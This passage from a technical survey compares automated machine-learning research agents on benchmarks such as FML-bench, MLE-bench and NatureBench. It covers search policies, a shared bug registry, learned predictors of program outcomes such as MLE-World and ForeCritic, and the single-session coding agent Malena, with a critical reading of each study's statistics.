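| OpenEvolve | 0.239 | 0.062 | 52.8% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.231 | 0.033 | 40.4% |
| AIRA-dojo's MCTS agent | 0.219 | 0.044 | 28.4% |

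Autoresearch falls from first place on the dense tasks to sixth on the sparse ones, as the explanation predicts. But nearly all of its gap behind The AI Scientist v2 comes from two sparse tasks, the colored digits and a task on learning image features without labels. On the other seven sparse tasks, Autoresearch averages 0.035 and The AI Scientist v2 averages 0.036, and the other four original agents do worse than both.

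The density measure is also a weak test of the idea. It comes from the same runs whose results it is meant to explain, so a task counts as dense partly because the agents did well on it. It also depends on the size of the gains, not just their frequency. One sparse task, recognizing images unlike the training data, starts at 0.930 out of 1. No edit can gain more than 0.07, so the task could count as sparse even if every edit helped.

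Autoresearch did not clearly stall on the sparse tasks either. It reached its best validation score at step 88 on average, later than any of the other five original agents. It also had the largest generalization gap on these tasks, a difference of 0.023 between validation and test improvement, which may explain part of the drop.

### Switching when progress stops

AdaptiveSearch begins as Autoresearch and switches to a broader search when progress slows. From step 51 on, it checks how much the best validation score has improved over the previous 50 steps. If the normalized gain is 0.025 or less, it switches permanently. It then starts up to three branches from the best candidates so far and develops each one greedily in turn. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, not just different settings.

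The threshold is the same for every task, so it is strict where little improvement is possible. On the image-recognition task with a maximum gain of 0.07, greedy search would need to achieve more than a third of that gain in 50 steps to avoid the switch. AdaptiveSearch can therefore switch away from greedy search while greedy search is still making progress.

The new agent averaged 0.208 over all 18 tasks, the highest of the seven. This is only weak evidence that greedy and broad search complement each other, because the agent's lead of about 0.015 over the next two is roughly one standard error, and its lead in win rate amounts to two or three comparisons out of 108.

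The researchers also designed the agent after seeing the other six agents' results on these tasks, and they didn't test it on any others. Once it has branched, the agent receives advice on whether to try deeper changes or return to a successful direction. That advice depends partly on how far the earlier agents had moved from the baseline on the same task, which an agent wouldn't know on a new task. The advice may have helped as much as the branches did. Giving Autoresearch the same advice without the branches would help separate the two effects.

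Other agents also change strategy when they stall. In *MLEvolve* (2026), the agent can take ideas from other branches when one branch has gone several steps without improvement, and it combines several branches when the whole search stalls. Srikanth and colleagues ran the redesigned AIDE, which also switches strategies, and the greedy version it started from on the FML-bench tasks. The redesigned version did better, but its prompts and memory had also changed.

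### Which measures tracked performance

FML-bench compared 12 measures of the agents' search behavior with the final test improvement across the 324 runs. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

| Measure | Correlation with final improvement |
|---|---|
| Average best validation improvement so far | +0.78 |
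| Step of the first improvement | −0.29 |
| Spread of the code over many directions | −0.14 |
| Greatest distance from the original code | +0.12 |
| Number of distinct solution types, relative to steps | +0.01 |
| Token cost | −0.01 |
| Running time | −0.09 |

Of the seven, only the first four pass the usual test of statistical significance. Runs with early gains tended to finish well. Runs that moved far from the original code in a few directions also tended to finish well, but this tendency was much weaker.

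These correlations don't show that an agent would do better if it copied the pattern. The strongest correlation is partly automatic, because a run that gains early and keeps its gains has both a high average and a high final score. The step at which a run first improves may mostly reflect how easy the task is. Its correlation is −0.44 on the dense tasks and 0.02 on the sparse ones.

The evidence for focused exploration is weaker still. Neither of its two measures is significant within the dense tasks or the sparse tasks, so the overall correlation may come from differences between the two groups. With 12 measures, one or two weak results could also reach significance by chance.

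Using more tokens between experiments was not associated with better results, but the highest token use among the agents was only about 2.5 times the lowest. Every agent had 100 steps, so the comparison can't show whether more experiments would have improved results.

Diversity had looked more important in the first version of *FML-bench*, from October 2025, which covered eight tasks and three agents. It measured diversity as the average distance of the programs from their common center and linked it to better results on five tasks. In the newer study, the same measure has a correlation of only 0.09 with performance, which is not significant. The earlier result may have come from differences in how many steps the agents completed. Claude Code, the least diverse agent, completed only 7% of its 100 steps on average, so it had little chance to produce either varied programs or good ones.

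## Where the search budget is lost, and replacing runs with predictions

FML-bench gave every agent 100 experiments per task and compared the final results. In August 2026 Au and colleagues audited AIDE and ML-Master to see how agents waste such a budget. They found that the agents run into the same bugs in every branch, tune and explore too little, and ignore data analysis. Two papers from October 2026 replace many of the runs with a trained model's predictions.

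### How ML-Master searches

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, kept AIDE's three operators but replaced its greedy policy with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Three workers search different branches at once, and each chooses its next candidate by UCT value. AIRA-dojo's version of UCT averages the candidates' rescaled scores. ML-Master averages rewards instead:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the program is defective,} \\ r_q + r_d + r_s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

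Each of the three terms is 0 or 1. A program gets *r_q* if it beats the best score so far, *r_d* if it fixes its parent's bug, and *r_s* if it completes a phase of improvement. The size of an improvement doesn't matter, so raising the record from 0.850 to 0.851 gives the same reward as raising it to 0.950. A branch that alternates between bugs and fixes averages about 0, the same as a branch of working programs that never set a record.

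To stop unproductive work, ML-Master abandons a candidate after more than three attempts fail to improve on its best ancestor by a relative 0.1%, and abandons a chain of repairs once it exceeds 20.

Its memory is narrower than AIDE's. The scaffold gives the backbone model insights and results from the parent and from candidates at the same depth in parallel branches, and puts them in the model's reasoning instead of its instructions.

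With DeepSeek-R1, ML-Master won medals in 29.3% of attempts on the full MLE-bench in 12 hours. AIDE, using the same model, won medals in 14.7% in a single run. Liu and colleagues did not test the search, the memory and the parallel workers separately, so any of them could explain the gain. AIRA-dojo's results, published a month later, make the search policy the least likely explanation of the three.

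### The same bug in every branch

The audit used nine tabular Kaggle tasks and GPT-5-mini as the only backbone. Each agent had two hours on 22 CPU cores and made ten runs per task, or 90 in all. Au and colleagues count a finish in the top 10% of the human leaderboard as a gold medal. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a finish just inside the top 10% would earn only bronze on MLE-bench.

ML-Master shares AIDE's weakness that only the child repairing a crashed program sees the error. The fix is a registry of bugs that all branches share:

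1. When a program crashes, the scaffold shortens the error output to the type of error, a brief signature and the strategy that caused it.
2. It adds this record to the registry. If a later program gets past the error, the registry also stores what worked.
3. It puts a list of banned patterns and proven fixes into every drafting and improving prompt. A debugging prompt gets the entries that match the current error.
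4. It closes a branch immediately if the program times out or prints nothing.

A typical entry concerns LightGBM, a decision-tree library whose installed version no longer accepts the "early_stopping_rounds" argument in its training call. In one run on a rainfall task, plain AIDE wrote 74 programs, only two of which worked, and its best test score was 0.875. With the registry, 31 of 39 programs worked, and the agent had time to build an ensemble of three models that scored 0.952.

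Over all 90 runs, AIDE changed as follows:

| Measure | Plain AIDE | With the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that repeat a known bug | 46% | 7.8% |
| Programs that run without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Average attempts to get past a bug | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Runs with a valid submission | 73 (81%) | 90 (100%) |
| Gold medals | 22 | 38 |

Only 45.3% of plain AIDE's programs failed, so the 46% is presumably an average over runs or tasks. Either way, nearly all failures were repeats.

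The medal gains are concentrated in fewer tasks than the gains in reliability. Ten of AIDE's 16 additional golds come from the rainfall task, where it had won none before. ML-Master went from 18 golds to 29, and ten of the 11 additional golds come from a satellite navigation task. The number of working programs in a run correlated only weakly with the final score (0.22).

Sharing bugs between branches can't explain the whole effect. With the registry, 69% of AIDE's runs had a valid submission at the first step, compared with 3% without it. An empty registry can't help the first draft, so either the registry already held entries or the prompts differed in some other way. The published programs suggest that the prompts differed, because both examples from the registry runs print their scores in a special format that neither baseline example uses.

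### Tuning, exploration and ignored analysis

The second fault is that agents often leave settings such as the learning rate untuned even when they have time left. Au and colleagues added tuning instructions to the prompt. They also had GPT-4o grade each program's tuning from 0 to 3 and used the grade to adjust the score that guides the search. They report that AIDE's test score rose by up to 0.388.

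Better tuning can't have produced a gain that large, because plain AIDE's six successful runs on this task already averaged 0.969 on a metric with a maximum of 1. Counting the four failed runs as zero lowers that average to 0.581, a drop of 0.388. The same arithmetic reproduces the reported gains on three other tasks. On these four tasks, the fix evidently prevented failed runs but hardly changed the quality of the successful ones. In ML-Master, the adjusted score could even do harm by pushing the agent toward tuning code that crashed.

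For the third fault, weak exploration, the audit tried Thompson sampling. This rule describes the quality of each candidate with a probability distribution, draws one random number from each distribution and expands the candidate with the highest draw. Every candidate starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After a run with a reward *r* between 0 and 1, the update is

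$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1 - r).$$

Suppose the agent expands candidate A and gets a reward of 0.8, then expands B and the program crashes, for a reward of 0. A now has Beta(1.8, 1.2), with a mean of 0.60, and B has Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 0.33. B's draw will beat A's about 22% of the time. If B crashes again, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 3) and that chance drops to 14%. The agent therefore tries a failing branch less and less often but never rules it out. In the audit, if the same error keeps recurring, the agent also returns to the point where it first appeared and samples among the candidates there.

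When AIDE started with 20 drafts instead of five, Thompson sampling cut its failed runs from 33 to 15 of 90. Plain AIDE with five drafts failed only 17 times in the registry experiment, so the new rule may mostly have undone harm from the extra drafts. In MLEvolve, where only the selection rule changed, Thompson sampling did better on five tasks, tied on one and did worse on three, and most of the differences were within the noise. Au and colleagues suggest that selection helps little because the backbone often writes nearly the same program again, which makes the tree "wide only on paper".

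To test the fourth fault, they gave the agents a deliberately misleading analysis of the data. The scores didn't change significantly. AIDE acknowledged the analysis in 21% of cases, and the analysis affected its choice of input columns in 5%. This is weak evidence that agents can't use analysis, because they should ignore a bad one. Both agents' prompts also tell the backbone to avoid exploratory analysis. A correct and useful analysis would have been a better test.

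### Would a stronger backbone need these fixes?

The audit took more than a thousand two-hour runs, and Au and colleagues estimate that a frontier model would have cost about ten times as much per token. They therefore tested only one backbone.

The gains from a shared record would probably shrink with a better backbone. On MLE-bench, AIDE failed to submit a valid file much less often with o1-preview than with GPT-4o, which leaves fewer failures to prevent. A longer run would also shrink the gains, because six wasted steps matter much less in 24 hours than in two. But no backbone can learn in advance which library versions a machine has or how long a program will take on it, so a shared record of these facts should stay useful even if it adds fewer than 16 medals.

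### MLE-World: predicting what a program will print

The registry prevents crashes that the agent has seen before. MLE-World, the model that Ko and colleagues trained on about 500,000 AIDE programs and their outputs, is meant to predict new crashes too. It takes a program, a summary of the data, the list of installed packages and the time limit. It predicts the type of error (if any), the printed output, the validation score and whether the program will write a submission file.

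The model is Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, fine-tuned for 43 hours on eight H200 GPUs. More than half of the programs in its training data had crashed, and another 7% had timed out.

On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 MLE-bench tasks, the trained model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training. It was weakest on timeouts, at 46%. Its predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one in 78.1% of cases. That is accurate enough to spot a bad program, but the scores of good candidates often differ by much less than 5%.

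At each step of AIDE, the backbone writes four candidate programs, MLE-World predicts their outputs before any of them runs, and the scaffold uses the predictions to arrive at one program. Ko and colleagues tried five ways of doing this, such as choosing the candidate with the best predicted score, repeatedly revising a program in response to its predicted output, or writing a new program that combines the four. The resulting program always runs in the basic version, but in the gated version it runs only if MLE-World's confidence is low or the program looks like the best so far. Otherwise the search continues from the predicted output. The final submission always has a real validation score.

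Each version had 12 hours per run and three runs on each of the 17 tasks. The backbone was Qwen3.5-9B.

| How the four candidates become one | Percentile rank, basic | Percentile rank, gated | Hours of real runs, basic | Hours of real runs, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AIDE, no predictions | 45.4 | – | 9.9 | – |
| Repeated revision | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Judging in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
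| Combining all four | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Best predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

Gating saved 30–40% of the execution time with no clear loss of quality. The agent still ran for 12 hours because it used the saved time to write and screen more programs. In a separate eight-hour test, a gate that skipped program runs at random matched the percentile rank but used 5.5 hours of execution instead of 4.5.

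Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding crashes. Ko and colleagues stopped recorded runs at 153 points and compared ways of choosing among the same four candidates. A random choice averaged the 10.9th percentile. Choosing at random among the programs that MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 16.4, and choosing the one with the best predicted score added another 0.7, which is within the noise. Running all four and choosing the one with the best real validation score gave 19.8.

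Crashes were also unusually common. In eight-hour runs with this small backbone, 84% of the programs that plain AIDE executed crashed. A stronger backbone would produce far fewer crashing programs to screen out.

The comparison also favors MLE-World because it was trained on half a million earlier runs, all on these 17 tasks, while plain AIDE had no data from earlier runs. On three tasks outside its training data, MLE-World's accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek. The best gated version saves 4.3 hours of execution per run compared with plain AIDE, so it takes about 80 runs to recover the GPU time spent training the model, not counting the time spent running the programs that supplied its data.

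### World Reward Models: predicting only the winner

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent only needs to know which of two programs will score higher, not what they will print. The paper calls a model that predicts this directly a World Reward Model. Its own model, ForeCritic, takes the task, a report on the data and two complete programs as input, and returns the probability that each program would score higher.

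They adapted a 9-billion-parameter model using 5,000 pairs of programs from 26 MLE-bench tasks, each labelled to show which program got the better test score. Zheng and colleagues had collected the pairs for their study of prediction before execution. Training took about 33 GPU-hours.

On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic picked the winner 79.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, which had no such training, were right 61.5% and 58.8% of the time on the full collection. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores identifies the test winner only 72.2% of the time.

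ForeCritic outperformed real validation scores, but it had learned from test results on the same tasks, and many of the programs in the later pairs had also appeared in training. On 501 pairs where both programs were new, its accuracy was 71.5%.

In AIDE and ML-Master, ForeCritic replaces every run during the search. It compares each new program with the best so far, and the agent uses the resulting probability in place of the score or reward. The agent executes only the program it submits, and repairs it if it crashes. ForeAgent, by Zheng and colleagues, already holds a tournament between candidates and runs only the winner. There, ForeCritic replaces the language model that judged the matches.

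Lee and colleagues tested the three agents on ten tasks, with one run per task. They also tried Jev, a general-purpose decision model that picks the better program only 56% of the time.

| Agent | Score, original | Score, ForeCritic | Score, Jev | Minutes per task, original | Minutes per task, ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.499 | 53 | 12 |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.609 | 0.484 | 62 | 8 |
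| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.472 | 69 | 15 |

The time savings are large, but the scores are weak evidence of the effect on quality. Each score averages ten different metrics, and on three of the tasks a lower number is better, so a worse result on those three raises the average. Each task was also run only once. Quality could therefore have fallen despite the near-identical scores for AIDE and ML-Master.

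### When the predictor is wrong in the same direction

A search chooses the candidates that the predictor rates highest, so it favors those the predictor overrates, just as it favors candidates whose validation scores were high by luck. If the predictor's errors are independent, writing more candidates can compensate, but it takes many more. In an idealized calculation by Lee and colleagues, a judge that is right on 61.5% of pairs needs 907 candidates to choose as well as ForeCritic would from eight.

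More candidates don't help if the predictor consistently overrates one kind of program. Suppose it adds 0.03 to the score of every ensemble, the best ensemble would really score 0.85, and a single network would score 0.86. AIDE with ForeCritic would keep refining ensembles and run nothing until the end. MLE-World's gate would expose the error sooner, because it runs any program predicted to set a record. But neither predictor learns from runs during the search, so the next ensemble would also look like a record and use up another run.

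Underrated programs are a harder problem for the gate. At the confidence threshold that Ko and colleagues chose, it would skip 99.6% of the running time of programs that MLE-World predicts will succeed without setting a record. A good program with a mediocre prediction will therefore almost never run, and nothing corrects the mistake. The bonus for uncertainty is meant to help, and in an eight-hour test it raised the average percentile from 38.6 to 45.4, with standard errors of 3.5 and 2.4. But the bonus depends on MLE-World's confidence, so it can't help a program that the model underrates with high confidence.

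Lee and colleagues construct a case in which predicting the whole output causes a systematic error. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Each also prints ten irrelevant yes-or-no lines, which read "yes" 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. A model limited to a single rate per program estimates (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for A and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for B. It always ranks B above A because the irrelevant lines outnumber the success result.

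Real language models don't have this restriction, and the problem hardly appears in MLE-World. In a smaller experiment, Ko and colleagues trained one version to predict only the score and the submission file, and another to predict the printed output and the error type as well. On programs where both versions predicted a score, the first was within 10% of the real score in 90% of cases and the second in 89%. The second version predicted a score for more of the programs that had a real one.

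Neither paper deliberately biases a predictor and measures how much worse the agent scores. All three agents scored lower with Jev, but this is weak evidence about the effect of bias, because a judge that is right 56% of the time makes mostly random errors and the averages combine different metrics.

The closest thing to a natural example is six failed runs in Ko and colleagues' eight-hour tests. In 938 of their 978 steps, no candidate had both a prediction of success and a usable predicted score, so the scaffold fell back on the program least likely to crash. But a submission needs a correctly formatted file and an acceptable validation score as well as a program that doesn't crash. The agent kept drafting and debugging and never reached the improving stage. The version that combines all four candidates produced a valid submission on five of the same six task-and-seed pairs, so the tasks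 could be solved.

Short pilot runs are one way to improve predictions about which program to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had AIRA-dojo's greedy agent write 15 candidates per step and run only the one a language model chose. They asked the model only for comparisons because they had found models unreliable at forecasting absolute scores. A second version spent five minutes on pilot runs, with less data or shorter training, before drafting or improving a program. In tests on recorded pairs, choices were correct 78.5% of the time with five-minute pilots, compared with 65–67% for three frontier models without pilots.

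On 20 research tasks, the average normalized score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 without pilots and 0.729 with them. Both versions reached the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours, though their advantage over it was barely statistically significant. Pilot runs can also mislead systematically. When the agent simplified a program by removing its learning-rate schedule or data augmentation, the choices became much less accurate because many programs depended on those parts.

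## Malena: one coding-agent session against search scaffolds

Most of the agents so far rely on a scaffold to decide what to try next. On October 1, 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues, at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, published experiments on how much scaffold a strong backbone still needs. They started with plain chat calls and added one part of a scaffold at a time, keeping the backbone, hardware and time limit the same. The version that won the most medals, which they call Malena, was also one of the simplest. It is a single coding agent that works for 24 hours and plans its own search. With one strong backbone, Malena beat four published scaffolds by wide margins, but with other backbones the results were much closer.

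### From chat calls to a coding agent

Most of the tests used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the team ran on its own servers. Each run had one Nvidia A100 GPU, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory. The first tests covered 29 MLE-bench competitions.

The simplest version, Chat, gives the backbone the task description and a preview of the data, much as AIDE does. The backbone returns a complete program and the scaffold runs it. If the program fails, the scaffold sends back the error message and asks for a corrected program, repeating this until one produces a valid submission.

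The next version, Oneshot, starts a coding agent in a folder with the data. The agent can read the files, run small tests and fix its own errors before it makes one full training run. It must save the program, the predictions, a validation score and a written description of the method. Both versions have up to six hours.

Direct access to files and execution had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another strong open-weight model, improved substantially, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B improved less. The paper shows how large these gains were only in a chart. Chat stops at its first valid submission, which would favor Oneshot, but the team also compared repeated attempts by both over six hours.

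### Four search policies and one without a scaffold's plan

The team then strung Oneshot sessions together for 24 hours under four policies: greedy search, "Chain" (always the latest program), "Best-of-N" (a fresh start each time) and UCB1. UCB1 is related to UCT but compares all the programs in the tree at once. It continues from the program *n* with the highest

$$\frac{\sigma(n)}{|V|-1} + 0.75\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|V|+1)}{C(n)+1}}.$$

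|*V*| is the number of programs and *C(n)* is how many children the program has. *σ(n)* is its rank, counted from 0 for the worst, according to the best score anywhere in its branch. AIRA-dojo's version of UCT uses the average instead, which can hide one excellent program among failures.

In a tree of five programs, each step up in rank adds 0.25 to a program's UCB1 score. The second term is 1.00 for a program with no children and 0.71 for a program with one, a difference of 0.29. UCB1 therefore scores a program with no children above one that ranks one place higher but has a child.

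Malena drops the policy altogether. One session runs for the whole 24 hours, and the agent can build any number of programs and register any number of submissions. The scaffold prompts the agent to keep working whenever it ends a turn early.

| Method | Percentile rank, own choice | Percentile rank, oracle selection | Malena's lead in medal rate (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | – |
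| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 6.6 points (0.4 to 12.9) |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 6.6 points (0.5 to 12.8) |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 7.7 points (1.1 to 14.8) |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 11.9 points (5.6 to 18.6) |

No search policy was significantly better than another, but the results do not rule out a useful gain. The largest gap, between UCB1 and Best-of-N, was 2.71 percentile points (95% CI −1.44 to +6.60). The 24-hour tests had only three or four runs per competition, while Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten.

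Malena won medals in 59.4% of its runs, significantly more than any of the four policies. Its lead in percentile rank was significant only over Chain and Best-of-N.

It isn't clear that this lead comes from letting the agent plan its own search. Malena also had tools that the Oneshot sessions lacked: a register of submissions, a display of hardware use and remaining time, and a way to run jobs in the background. Without the display and background jobs, its medal rate fell to 50.6%, slightly below the 52.8% that the reported differences imply for greedy search. Removing only the background jobs did no harm, so the display seems to matter most, presumably because an agent that has to divide up a whole day needs to know how much time is left.

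Small changes could also make Malena worse. When the scaffold sent four automatic reminders of the elapsed time, the medal rate dropped to 48.9%, a larger loss than Malena's lead over greedy search. The results therefore support the claim that one well-equipped session does at least as well as an imposed search, but not that autonomy by itself wins more medals.

### Choosing what to submit

Best-of-N found programs about as good as Malena's, but it lost 6.8 percentile points when choosing among them without the test scores, compared with 1.9 for Malena. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that scores within a single session can be compared with one another because they use the same validation split, while separate sessions each design their own.

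They tested three remedies on independent Oneshot attempts over 12 hours. Giving all the attempts a common starting program with a shared validation method cut the loss from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the oracle score also fell, from 68.0 to 63.3, which means the programs were worse or less varied, and the final result was no better. Stricter written rules on validation made little difference.

The third remedy was a hidden validation split, similar to the one that had raised AIRA2's score by 15 percentile points after a day. Here the final score was 61.6 with the hidden split and 62.6 without it. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because these attempts were independent and more reliable validation scores could help only with the final choice, whereas in AIRA2 they also guided the search. Reserving the hidden split also left less data for training.

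### More agents and less memory

The next tests added other agents, on 14 competitions chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard:

| Version | Percentile rank | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malena | 66.5 | 55.7% |
| With helper agents for parts of the work | 63.6 | 45.2% |
| Three independent sessions | 67.8 | 52.4% |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 33.3% |

Three sessions that exchanged messages did significantly worse than a single session. Three sessions that did not exchange messages found better programs than the single session but were worse at choosing among them, so they performed about the same overall.

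All three sessions competed for a single GPU, whereas each of AIRA2's workers, which gained from a shared population, had its own GPU. Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few ways of coordinating agents and that nearly all their evidence concerns a single worker. Their results don't show that a lab with eight GPUs should run eight separate sessions.

A day-long session could also overflow the model's context, which is a common argument for an outside memory. To test this, the team cut the context limit from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten competitions. The agent then had to summarize its history an average of 9.5 times per run, losing about three-quarters of it each time. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but with only 40 runs at each limit, the difference could be due to chance.

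### The match against four published scaffolds

The team then compared Malena to four open-source scaffolds on 30 competitions, with 24 hours each. For this comparison, they fixed four of the faulty tasks on OpenAI's list, removing leaked answers from three and restoring the missing molecules in the chemistry task.

MLEvolve, from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is the only one of the four that still uses chat calls. It starts with Monte Carlo tree search, giving a reward of −1 for a failed program, 1 for a working one and 2 for a new best in its branch. Over time, it increasingly skips the tree and picks from the best programs overall, with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the chances among three programs would be 55%, 27% and 18%. It also searches a memory of earlier plans and repaired bugs before it writes new code.

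*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, which uses a coordinating agent rather than a search tree. The coordinator calls specialists for tasks such as setting priorities, programming and running experiments. The specialists leave their plans, logs and results in shared files, so the next one can read the evidence instead of a short summary. The coordinator keeps only a map of these files in its context.

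Arbor keeps a tree of ideas rather than programs. A coordinator chooses an idea, and another agent tests it in a separate copy of the code.

ScienceFlow, from Huawei, saves whole working folders, including trained models, so the agent can return to an earlier state without retraining. When a stretch of work ends, the backbone chooses a saved or current folder and either extends its approach or changes direction. A separate controller decides which jobs may use the GPU and stops those that seem unlikely to produce anything useful.

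These are the medal rates when each system chose its own submission:

| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

Malena has a large lead over every rival only with GLM 5.2. The team also used this backbone for most of its own experiments, on nearly the same competitions, so Malena may suit it unusually well. With Kimi K3, Malena and Arbor won the same number of medals, though Malena was 4.3 points ahead in percentile rank. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist were slightly but not significantly ahead of Malena.

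With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest backbone, MLEvolve averaged the 43rd percentile and Malena the 32nd. This difference is significant, but the difference in medal rate is not. A weaker model seems to benefit from a scaffold that plans the work for it. Gemma's context window is also shorter, at 256,000 tokens, which may hurt a day-long session.

MLEvolve loses some medals in choosing which program to submit rather than in the search. With Kimi K3 and oracle selection, it would have won medals in 63.3% of runs, close to Malena's 65.6%. But it submits the program with the best self-reported validation score, and won medals in only 50.0%. A better selection rule might recover much of the difference without changing the search.

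Because the competitions are old and public, the team also compared Malena's programs with 1,350 published ones to check for copied solutions, and found no suspicious overlap. This makes copied code unlikely, but the backbone could still have memorized which methods won.

NatureBench partly addresses that worry. Its tasks come from recent papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and the agent tries to beat the paper's published result. The team used 40 tasks and allowed eight hours for each. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published result on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%, respectively.

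NatureBench lets an agent check its real score any number of times and counts the best one. Malena typically checked 16 times per run, AiScientist 18 times, and MLEvolve only 8 times. MLEvolve therefore had fewer chances to record a good score, which may explain part of its deficit.

### Did the rivals run at their best?

The rival scaffolds' own papers report much better results. *ScienceFlow* reports a medal rate of 70.2% on all 75 competitions with an earlier release of DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the match, the scaffold reached 34.4% with the later release.

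The match conditions can't easily explain most of this difference. At its published rates for Low, Medium and High competitions, ScienceFlow would score about 71% on the mix used in the match. It originally had up to two GPUs, and its developers estimate that using one would lower its score by at most 7 points. Repairing three leaky tasks could lower it by at most another 10. Subtracting both leaves about 54%, still some 20 points above the match result. The team ran ScienceFlow with one worker on this backbone, and the machine had less memory, but neither difference has a measured effect large enough to close the gap.

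Chen and colleagues report that AiScientist with GLM-5 won medals in 81.8% of attempts on MLE-bench Lite, compared with 68.2% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5. AiScientist started more slowly but kept improving after Codex had levelled off. Malena's scaffold, by contrast, prompts the agent to continue until the time runs out, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two results.

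The same developers found large effects when they removed parts of their systems, each time on the 22 Lite competitions:

| System | Part removed | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AiScientist | shared project files | 81.8% → 50.0% |
| MLEvolve | its version of tree search | 81.8% → 68.2% |
| MLEvolve | memory | 81.8% → 68.2% |
| ScienceFlow | returning to saved folders | 80.3% → 66.7% |
| ScienceFlow | control of GPU jobs | 80.3% → 69.7% |

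These results are good evidence that the parts matter inside their own scaffolds, but weaker evidence that a coding agent needs them. AiScientist's specialists start each job with little memory of earlier work, so removing the shared files leaves them almost nothing to build on. Malena's agent still has the whole conversation and its own working folder. In *MLEvolve*, the version without the new search still used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, so the experiment compares two search methods rather than search with a self-directed session.

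Uneven tuning is a more serious objection to the comparison. Brilliantov and colleagues fixed bugs in MLEvolve and ScienceFlow that had broken their calls to GLM 5.2, and tried other settings for several competing systems. When MLEvolve used DeepSeek V4 Flash on ten competitions, lowering the reasoning effort from maximum to medium increased the number of programs tried per run from 18.5 to 62.8 and the share of runs that won medals from zero to 25%.

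They used medium effort for DeepSeek but kept MLEvolve at maximum effort with the other models, because they consider the problem specific to DeepSeek. They report no such comparison for GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, so MLEvolve might do better at medium effort with those models too. The checks on Arbor were also too small to show much. In the test of its early-stopping rule, the confidence interval for the default setting ran from 0% to 100%.

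### What a session costs

Malena uses more inference compute than most of its rivals. At market prices for GLM 5.2, one run cost $12.12, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. Both generated similar amounts of text, but Malena's backbone reprocesses one growing conversation at every turn. Brilliantov and colleagues assume that repeated text costs a tenth of the normal input price, or about 3.5 cents per million tokens, so $10 covers almost 290 million repeated tokens.

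Hardware still costs more than either. Renting an A100 for 24 hours costs $24 to $85, so the full bill for Malena is only 12–39% higher than for AiScientist. Dividing each full bill by the system's medal rate gives its cost per medal. At the lowest hardware price, AiScientist is slightly cheaper, at $55 per medal against $58 for Malena, but at the highest price Malena is cheaper, at $155 against $185.

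Inference prices can also change the ranking. Kimi K3 costs more than four times as much per output token as GLM 5.2. MLEvolve generates a lot of output and gets no discount for reusing earlier text, so it was the most expensive of the four systems tested with Kimi K3.

### The session still searches

Brilliantov and colleagues also examined what the agents did during their runs by saving the code at many points and having GLM 5.2 label the techniques in it, such as data augmentation or combining several models.

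Malena usually builds one pipeline early and spends the rest of the day changing parts of it. In a contest to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails, it settled on a two-stage design within the first 17 of 80 saved versions. One stage turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the other finds the most similar known whales. In the remaining 63 versions, Malena swapped the image model, raised the resolution, adjusted the threshold for labeling a whale as unknown, or combined models. Each change could reuse the data-loading and validation code, and often the trained models.

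Malena's session resembles a chain of revisions more than a broad tree, but the agent can change its approach as it goes. Early in a run, it worked about equally on data, features, model design and training. Later it focused increasingly on combining models and adjusting their outputs. By contrast, MLEvolve's mix of techniques hardly changed after the first tenth of the run. Malena also behaved differently at the same hour depending on its total time limit, which suggests that it was planning around the deadline.

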